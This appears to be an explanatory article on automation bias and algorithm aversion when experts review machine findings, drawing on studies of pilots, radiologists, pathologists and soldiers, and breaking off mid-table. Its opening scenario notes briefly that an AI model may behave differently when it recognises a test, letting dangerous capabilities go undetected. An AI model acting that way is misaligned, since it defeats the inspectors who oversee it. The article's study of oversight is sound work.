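# Automation bias when experts review machine-generated findings

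## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or fails to report, with less checking than the evidence warrants. Psychologists studying cockpit automation described it in the 1990s, and the same problem comes up wherever a person has to approve a machine's work. Suppose an inspector for an international body receives a report on a declared model, meaning an AI model that a state has reported to the body under an agreement. AI agents ran the tests, graded the answers and wrote the report, concluding that the model stayed within an agreed limit on, say, its ability to help with cyberattacks. The inspector must sign the report or reject it. Such inspections have so far only been proposed.

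The report could be wrong even if nobody tampered with it. The grading agent may have misread some answers, or the tests may have run with a faulty setting. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this behaviour has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The inspector could read the full transcripts, which are attached, or have a technician repeat some of the tests. But checking would take days, other reports are waiting, and the last forty were fine.

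### Omission and commission errors

A machine finding is any verdict, warning, label or report that an automated system produces and passes to a person for review. A case is flagged if the machine reports a problem and cleared if it reports none. A false alarm is a flagged case with no real problem, and a miss is a cleared case with a real problem.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of experiments, distinguishes two errors that people can make when a machine is wrong. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not report it. A commission error is following a wrong machine finding even though other available evidence contradicts it.

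*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes real cases of both omission and commission errors. The omission error was a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer that the software had failed to distinguish from a bright sky. The driver, who died, had been watching a film and had ignored alerts to keep both hands on the wheel. The commission error was the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Officials trusted the system's figures despite plenty of evidence against them.

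An inspector who signs a wrong "within limits" report makes an omission error, since the agents missed a breach and the inspector then missed it too. The error is harder to classify if the inspector has read transcripts that show the breach. Signing could then be a commission error, because a written verdict of "no problem", unlike an unlit warning light, is something a person can follow against the evidence.

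### Why people stop checking

Complacency, a related term, means that the operator checks the machine, or the raw data behind it, less often than the machine's reliability justifies. Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias as separate topics. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to each.

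On this account, people have limited attention, and checking a machine's finding uses some of it. A person with nothing else to do can easily check. When they also have tasks to do by hand, each check takes attention away from those tasks, and most checks find no error because the machine is usually right. The person therefore gradually shifts their attention to the tasks where it makes a visible difference. Nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that the checks were unnecessary, so the shift continues until the machine errs. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions, when manual tasks competed with the automated one.

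Attention can fail at more than one point. An inspector who signs a wrong report may never have opened the folder, which Skitka called a "short-circuited analysis", or may have read the transcripts but given them less weight than the agents' conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey add that a person may look straight at the contradicting evidence without taking it in. A lighter workload should help an inspector who had no time to open the folder, but it may do nothing for one who opened it and believed the agents anyway.

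There is evidence for more than one of these explanations. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a data-labelling task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as expected if the cause is a shortage of attention. They were also less likely to correct it when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI, which looks more like misplaced belief than a shortage of attention.

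### Rejecting findings that are right

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject or discount machine advice that is correct or better than their own judgment. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* uses it more narrowly, for choosing a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. In their experiments, seeing the algorithm perform made people more averse to it, even when they had watched it beat the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who had made the same mistake.

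An inspector who once caught the agents in a serious mistake may therefore distrust forty sound reports. Wrongly rejecting a report also does harm, since it could lead to a false accusation against a state or weeks of repeated tests. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes attitudes to algorithms as dependent on context, with aversion in some settings and its opposite, algorithm appreciation, in others. Studies therefore need to count how often reviewers accept wrong findings and how often they reject correct ones, on the same set of cases, rather than ask whether people in general trust machines too much.

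### The four outcomes and the final error rate

A machine finding is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Let e be the machine's error rate, a the share of wrong findings that the reviewer accepts, and r the share of right findings that the reviewer rejects. The table shows each outcome as a share of all cases.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
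|---|---|---|
| Machine finding is right | correct result: (1 − e) × (1 − r) | new error: (1 − e) × r |
| Machine finding is wrong | error gets through: e × a | error caught: e × (1 − a) |

Two of the four leave a wrong result, and their sum is the error rate after review:

final error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × r

A reviewer who catches most of a machine's errors and rarely overturns its correct findings can still increase the total number of errors. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer accepts 40% of its wrong findings and overturns 5% of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 20 of them. The reviewer also overturns, on average, 47.5 of the 950 correct reports. That leaves 67.5 wrong results, or 6.75%, compared with 5% if the reviewer had signed every report unread.

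Review lowers the error rate only if r is smaller than e × (1 − a) / (1 − e). For the reviewer above, that limit is about 3.2%. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the limit drops to about 0.6%, or one in every 165 right findings overturned.

The formula assumes only two possible verdicts, so rejecting a wrong finding always produces the right one. It also gives all errors equal weight, but an arms-control body might well accept several needless re-tests to catch one concealed breach. And if rejection only triggers a re-test, rejecting a correct finding causes a delay but need not lead to a wrong result.

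### Why a low acceptance rate proves little

In ordinary work nobody knows which findings are wrong, so nobody can observe *a* directly. Researchers instead use cases whose answers they already know, or planted errors, which are wrong machine findings inserted on purpose to see how often reviewers catch them. Accepting few planted errors is not enough to make someone a good reviewer, because a reviewer who rejects everything accepts none of them and, with the 5% machine, would be wrong 95% of the time.

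*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single rate can be. The paper pools ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 80% of cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases, 14 points more often than they switched to a wrong one (20%). The 80% rate therefore mostly reflects people's tendency to keep their first answer rather than vigilance against AI errors.

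Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to split a person's yes-or-no decisions into two parts. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The criterion, written c, is the general readiness to accept advice of any quality. To compute d′, one converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. The pooled figures of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.4, where 0 means that the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. The criterion falls on the side of rejection. A warning to "be more sceptical" shifts only c, so it lowers a and raises r. Only a higher d′ lets a reviewer lower one without raising the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two systems can produce equal accuracy in their users while shifting the criterion differently, so an accuracy score can hide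 the change.

Asking people how much they trust the machine cannot replace counting errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Simple agreement rates do not show this either, since a person can often agree with a machine because both are often right.

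### Why an unaided baseline is necessary

Suppose a reviewer accepts 36% of wrong findings. Some of those cases are hard, and the reviewer would have got them wrong alone. The unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of reviewer does on the same cases without the machine, separates those errors from the ones the machine caused.

The accuracy model of Berger and colleagues makes the split explicit. It assumes that people never abandon an answer on which the machine agrees with them. Let h be the reviewer's unaided accuracy and f the chance that a reviewer who is right gives way to wrong advice. Then

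a = (1 − h) + h × f

With h at 80% and f at 20%, a is 36%. Of that, 20 points are errors the reviewer would have made anyway, and 16 are due to the machine's influence. The 80% is probably too high for cases the machine gets wrong, because those cases tend to be harder for people too. The pooled figures imply that people working unaided were right on roughly 73% of the cases the AI got right, but on only 57% of those it got wrong. The baseline therefore has to be reviewers' unaided accuracy on the same cases, not their general accuracy.

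Researchers disagree about how to score cases where the person and the machine make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis found that the older convention counts these cases as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves them out. The newer convention is better for studying automation bias because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matched the advice.

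Researchers can get a baseline by recording each person's answer before showing them the machine's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, did this and found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. But someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, and the inspector in the opening example reads the agents' conclusion before committing to one. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer in this way, so most of this literature may understate how readily an uncommitted reviewer accepts the machine's answer. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they provide little evidence about experts.

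Researchers can also measure automation bias by comparing people who use a machine with a separate group who work without it. Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task, in which they followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

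Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. Since the events were identical, the aid accounts for the difference. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions, but Skitka could not compare this with an unaided rate, because students without an aid had no directions to follow. Such a comparison is easier in a task with two verdicts, since one can count how often unaided readers reach the same wrong verdict.

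The same experiment illustrates the formula. The aid was wrong 12% of the time, and the students went along with 53% of those errors. They also failed to respond correctly to 5.6% of the events the aid had announced correctly, though some of these failures were surely slips by busy people rather than rejections of the aid. The final error rate was therefore 11.3%, compared with 16.3% for unaided students. The aided group showed strong automation bias and still did better overall, but it hardly improved on the aid itself, since a student who always followed the aid would have erred on 12% of events.

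*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the results of assisted decisions with those of the human alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. The AI-alone comparison is easy to forget, but an inspectorate needs it as much as the human-alone one to tell whether its inspectors improve on the AI's results.

### Three views of expert review

One view is that experts accept wrong machine findings, so a is high even among people trained to recognize the errors. Another is that experts discount correct findings, so r is the larger problem and much of the machine's value is lost. A third is that experts do both but still make fewer errors with the machine than without it.

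## The case that experts accept wrong machine findings: pilots and radiologists

To show that experts accept wrong machine findings, we need evidence that they follow a machine despite contrary evidence they could have checked, and some reason to think they would have judged the same cases correctly alone. Simulator studies of pilots provide both, while the best-known experiment on radiologists provides only the first. This section begins with studies of students because they provide much of the evidence on why people follow a wrong machine, although they cannot show what experts do.

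### Students who underrated the aid and followed it anyway

The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directions; 46% of them followed five or six of the six, and only one student followed none. They thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so overestimating its reliability does not explain why they followed it. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its directions were right, but when Skitka asked afterwards, the students put these figures at 81% and 82% on average. All of them also remembered that the gauges were always accurate.

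So people can rely on a machine more than they think it deserves. A student who believes that an aid is wrong nearly one time in five, and that a gauge on the same screen is never wrong, should check the gauge every time. These students already knew the aid was fallible, so a warning would not have given them new information.

The data give some support to a weaker version of the over-trust explanation. Students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate followed more of its wrong directions (a correlation of 0.59), and students who thought it often gave wrong directions followed fewer (−0.44). Skitka's text states this second relationship backwards at one point, but the signs in the table of correlations are clear. However, Skitka collected these opinions after the flights. A student who caught the aid's mistakes would make fewer errors and also think less of the aid, so the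 opinions may be a result of the errors rather than their cause.

Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid allowed the student to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This suggests that people can hand over monitoring to a machine without thinking especially highly of it. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than students without one, and they rated the work as equally difficult. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, as the attention account would predict, their tracking should have improved somewhat.

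In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper that draws on the experiments, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define over-trust more broadly. They count trust as miscalibrated whenever people rely on a system more than its performance warrants. By this definition, Skitka's students over-trusted the aid, whatever they thought of it. But the term then only describes their behaviour and cannot explain it.

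One of their own examples also involves people who followed a machine they had doubts about. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

### Failing to look, and discounting what one sees

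The students may have followed the aid's wrong directions because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three paper exercises that put both sources of information in front of students to make sure they saw both.

In the first exercise, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1.

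The average score was 0.01, which means no preference for either source. When one source was more reliable, most students followed the more reliable one, and when the two were equally reliable, the students split about evenly. Similar exercises about a car with an engine warning (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students) gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than discounted them.

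The exercises don't fully support this conclusion. Besides the need to look, they removed the joystick, the time pressure and the need to work out how reliable each source was. Someone might discount a gauge under pressure but still compare two stated percentages sensibly at a desk. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aeroplane exercise, scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

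Students also showed a different bias in the car and reactor exercises, where only one source reported a problem. They tended to trust that source, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor exercise, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a need for shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did.

In the simulator, the aid's wrong directions always called for action, while the gauges generally indicated that students should do nothing or do something different. Some of the commission errors may reflect a readiness to act rather than deference to the machine. If so, people should be more likely to follow a false alarm than a false all-clear. A readiness to act cannot explain the omission errors, though, because those were failures to act.

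*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides more direct evidence. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and most had an aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so a log recorded exactly which readings each student had checked.

In the first experiment, 18 of the 56 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had skipped at least one.

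The time that students spent on each reading gave a clue about what had happened. Those who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings stopped matching the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis:

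| What the student had done | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | 1 |

Of the four who could not correctly report the readings, three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied. The flow had been much lower than normal.

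Deliberate discounting was therefore rare in this experiment, which supports Skitka. Several of the other students completed every check without absorbing any of the information, so "failing to look" is too simple a description of the remaining cases. A record of which readings these students had opened would not distinguish them from careful students.

In the second experiment, most students (77 of 88) rejected the wrong diagnosis. Half of the 88 had already seen the aid fail once, which helped, but only nine of the other 44 accepted the diagnosis. These students had two practice sessions before the experiment, and diagnosing faults was their main task, whereas Skitka's students also had to attend to the joystick.

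Automation bias can also occur without a competing task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single-task work, including reading heart traces and looking for cancer on scans. They also describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote simulated prescriptions. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without the software, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

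People may also discount competing evidence more often when it is their own judgement rather than an instrument reading. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people saw a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Many people who saw the AI label therefore acted against their own judgement of the evidence. Interpreting an X-ray or a tissue sample requires this kind of judgement more than reading a gauge does.

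### Pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reviews simulator studies of professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays have largely replaced separate dials. These pilots know their instruments well and have trained for emergencies, so it would be reasonable to expect them to do better than students earning course credit.

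The main experiment dates from 1998. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would have five other indicators.

Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

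Caution does not easily explain why the pilots shut down the engine. Shutting down a healthy engine may be less dangerous than ignoring a fire, but the pilots themselves thought that leaving it running would have been safer. They also did not remember acting on the message alone. Mosier reports that pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that had confirmed the fire, although none of these had been present.

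Like the engineering students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, the pilots with this "phantom memory" recalled evidence that would have existed if the machine had been right. They may have misread the displays during the flight, or they may have filled in the missing signs later, when they had to explain their decision. In either case, a reviewer's own account of what they checked is poor evidence that they checked it.

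Mosier's explanation begins with how the job of flying has changed. Early pilots judged height, distance and weather largely from many imperfect cues outside the cockpit, and they got better at this with experience. Modern pilots mostly read instruments that are each very accurate, and they have to compare them deliberately to notice when one does not fit with the rest. But experienced pilots often judge at a glance that a situation "looks right", and pictorial displays encourage this. Their experience can then mislead them, because they see what they expect to see.

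In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. The crew apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The automation followed the crew's input, so this was not a wrong machine finding. But the setting looked much the same in either mode, and the crew did not notice the difference. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for the current mode and still made errors about the mode, so pilots, like students, can look at evidence without taking it in.

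The 1998 flights also included failures that the automation did not flag. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. We would expect the opposite if expertise simply protected people.

The engine-fire result has no conventional unaided baseline, but a pilot who sees no warning and no sign of fire has no reason to shut down an engine, so the false message must account for nearly all of these errors. It would still be a mistake to treat "virtually all" as the rate at which pilots accept wrong findings in general. A fire warning is urgent, and delay is dangerous if the fire is real, so a pilot may respond to it differently from someone with a week to review a report.

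### Pilots with and without an aid

Another simulation, from 1992, compared crews using an automated checklist with crews using a traditional one during an engine emergency. The automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the crews using it followed the advice, although cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among crews with the traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

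If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the automated checklist accounts for about 50 points of the 75% error rate, and the other 25 would have occurred anyway. This is still a very large effect for trained crews in a realistic emergency.

Aviation Today suggests that pilots may accept a computer's error out of self-doubt rather than misplaced faith in the system. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that they have missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. This seems plausible for any reviewer who arrives after the machine has done most of the work, though the simulation does not test it.

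A second comparison comes from a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues. Pilots had to work out whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail and then respond. Some had no aid, some had an aid that identified where the ice was, and some had one that also recommended what to do.

Pilots made considerably more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended an action.

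The icing experiment is probably the clearest evidence for the first view among these pilot studies. It tested experts, measured what they did without an aid, and included evidence they could see without searching through a display. It does not show whether the aids improved pilots' results overall, which would depend on how often the aids were wrong.

Pilots do respond to contradictions that they notice. Mosier describes a later study in which conflicting information led pilots to take more time, check more sources and double-check more often. The problem therefore seems to be that pilots fail to notice the conflict. The obvious remedies may not fix this. In a second experiment by Skitka, again with students, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify reduced the errors.

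### Radiologists and wrong suggestions on mammograms

A radiologist reading a mammogram has the main evidence on the screen. If radiologists accept wrong findings, it is therefore probably because of how they searched or interpreted the image, rather than because they never saw it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

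The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The years of experience come from an AuntMinnie news report, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
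|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The mammogram results at first seem to be the strongest evidence in the debate. Even radiologists with 15 years of experience miscategorized more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The least experienced categorized only about two or three of them correctly.

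However, the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment has no unaided baseline. The most experienced readers scored 82% when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. RSNA describes this as a fall in accuracy, which could be misread to mean that they would have scored 82% alone. The difference combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

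Suppose that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 75% of them correctly without any suggestion, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and right ones raised it by 7.3. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by just 4.5 points and right ones raised it by 32.3. The results are consistent with both scenarios, so the experiment could be a serious warning about experts, or it could mean that wrong suggestions hardly harmed the most experienced readers.

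Without a baseline, it is also impossible to confirm that the two sets of images were equally hard. The researchers chose which images would get wrong suggestions, so these need not have been the harder ones, but only unaided readings of the same images would show whether they were.

The case for automation bias still holds, because the errors tended to follow the system's suggestions. When the system suggested a category that was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than the others. Dratsch and colleagues measured this with a bias score, which averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Difficult images alone would not explain this pattern. Qualified readers also seem unlikely to get four out of five of these mammograms wrong by themselves. Wrong suggestions therefore very probably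 made the two less experienced groups less accurate, though by an unknown amount. The size of the effect is much less certain for the five most experienced radiologists.

The machine's suggestions were right for 70% of the main set of 40. If the accuracy figures in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of it correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so the first two groups would have done better by copying every suggestion.

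This is partly because all three groups also gave the wrong category on 18% to 20% of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. The radiologists followed the system too much on some images and too little on others. More general scepticism would have helped only with the images on which they followed it too much.

The less experienced readers seem to have had particular trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They matched the suggestion 80% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they gave a wrong category 80% of the time, though not necessarily the one the system suggested. The most experienced readers were no more likely to reject a right suggestion, but they resisted wrong ones much more often. There were only five of these experienced readers, so the exact difference doesn't deserve much weight.

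The researchers used mammograms from 2017 to 2019 and set the AI's error rate themselves to see how readers would respond. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the value of AI in a screening programme, which trials assess by testing whether radiologists with a working AI system find more cancers overall.

### Pathologists who gave up a correct answer

A 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, includes the baseline that the mammography experiment lacks. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, both with and without AI assistance. The researchers could therefore identify the cases in which AI advice had led an expert to abandon a correct answer.

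The experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. In 67 of these, they replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

This figure is not comparable to the mammography results, because the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For an acceptance rate, the denominator would be only the cases in which the AI was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of the 560 cases, for example, experts would have given up a correct answer in 38 out of 140, or 27%.

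The experiment on pathologists may also understate the problem for people who see the machine's conclusion first, as the radiologists did, because the pathologists had already made their own assessments. The experiment on radiologists could easily overstate the problem, because readers' ordinary mistakes also lower the scores.

Jovchevski and colleagues call the pathologists' behaviour "strong" automation bias, meaning that people defer to the machine after attending to evidence against it. In "weak" automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that the strong form may not be a bias, because an expert who feels unsure and knows that the AI usually does well might reasonably change their answer. The experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, so it cannot rule this out.

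They reply that the test is whether people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies, not how confident those people are, because self-doubt does not make a system more accurate. They give the example of a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income. The officer knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent such people, which is a specific reason to discount its "high-risk" label, but follows the label anyway because the system has usually been right before.

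The reply works for the loan officer but is less convincing for the pathologists, since nothing suggests they had any such reason to doubt the AI on the samples where it misled them. Deferring to a usually reliable adviser can be sensible even when it turns out badly. Still, the results give little support to deference as a general policy, because when these experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, they more often gave up a right answer than corrected a wrong one. The counts do not include the size of each change, so they do not show whether the experts' estimates became more or less accurate overall.

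## The case that experts discount correct machine findings: soldiers and intelligence analysts

When a machine is usually right, a reviewer can cause more errors by rejecting its right findings than by accepting its wrong ones. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, raising the share of right findings rejected by one percentage point adds as many errors as raising the share of wrong findings accepted by 19 points.

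If experts reject even a modest share of correct findings, the loss could be larger than the harm from automation bias. The best recent evidence that they do this comes from soldiers deciding on air strikes and from radiologists who had to state their beliefs as numbers. There is less evidence on intelligence analysts, whose work is closer to that of an inspector reading a report.

### Soldiers asked to approve a strike

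According to media reports, two AI systems, the Gospel and Lavender, have helped the Israeli military generate targets in Gaza. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that officers defer to such systems so much that human approval becomes a formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that these scholars frequently lack evidence for this assumption and overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high.

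Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey with simulated scenarios in which either an AI system or human analysts supplied the intelligence on a target.

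Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, goes further and claims "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

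The experiments are large, and the participants were military personnel rather than students. But an officer can think a finding is probably true and still not approve the strike. Officers presumably require more confidence that a target is genuine when more civilians are likely to die. Suppose they think that human analysts are right about 90% of targets and the machine is right about 80%. If they require 70% confidence when few civilians are nearby, they will approve targets from either source. If they require 85% when many civilians are nearby, they will approve only the human analysts' targets. The gap appears at high stakes even though the officers' opinion of the machine has not changed. The larger gap when expected collateral damage is high therefore doesn't show that danger makes people more averse to machines.

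A general reluctance to kill would lower approval for both sources, so it cannot by itself explain the difference in approval. But an officer might also want more certainty before striking on a machine's assessment than on a colleague's, even if they thought the two were equally accurate, perhaps because no colleague would share the blame if the target turned out to be a family home. The University of Haifa page mentions "accountability gaps" as a reason why people might prefer human assessments. Better evidence of the machine's accuracy might not change the decision of an officer who is worried about responsibility.

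A difference in approval rates shows which source the participants preferred, but not which one they should have preferred, so it cannot establish algorithm aversion. They may have trusted the human officers too much. They could also have approved too many of the machine's targets while approving even more from humans. If half of a machine's targets are genuine and officers approve 70% of all its targets, they are accepting many wrong findings, even if they would have approved 80% from a colleague. Preferring another source is also weak protection against automation bias, since Skitka's students followed their automated aid even though they knew their gauges were more reliable.

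If the soldiers had a fixed dislike of machines, some difference should have remained even with the extra detail, because the source was still a machine. The result fits better with soldiers who wanted to know the grounds for a strike and, when told nothing, assumed that a human officer had some. That would be a reasonable response to missing information, and "aversion" would be a misleading name for it.

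Finally, survey participants do not face the volume of work that these systems create. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Officers who are sceptical about a single scenario may be much less so by the fortieth target of a shift. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

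### How far radiologists moved towards the AI

To tell disbelief from reluctance to act, researchers need to ask people both what they believe and what they would do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. For each condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI model's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

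Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, and a perfect combination of human and AI assessments would have been more accurate than 86%. Yet the participants were no more accurate on average with the AI than without it. Seeing the AI's predictions did influence them, moving their estimates 18% closer to the AI's.

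Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know whether the radiologists had moved far enough. Their standard was Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. In outline, the comparison has four steps:

1. Take the radiologist's estimate without the AI and convert it to odds. Say that it is 20%, or 0.25.
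2. Work out how strong the AI's prediction is as evidence. If the AI gives this score four times as often to patients with the condition as to patients without it, the likelihood ratio is 4.
3. Multiply the two. The result is odds of 1, or a probability of 50%, which is the correct new estimate if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's.
4. Compare this with the probability that the radiologist reports for the same patient after seeing the AI's prediction.

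Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source can then have its own weight:

log odds with the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds without the AI

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation neglect" when b is smaller than d and "automation bias" when b is larger. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one because it covers only how much weight people give the machine, not how carefully they check it.

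In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26) and their own reading nearly full weight (d = 0.88). The table shows how these weights would change three estimates, assuming that the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's.

| Estimate without the AI | Likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction | Correct new estimate | Estimate with the measured weights |
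|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 10 | 71% | 35% |
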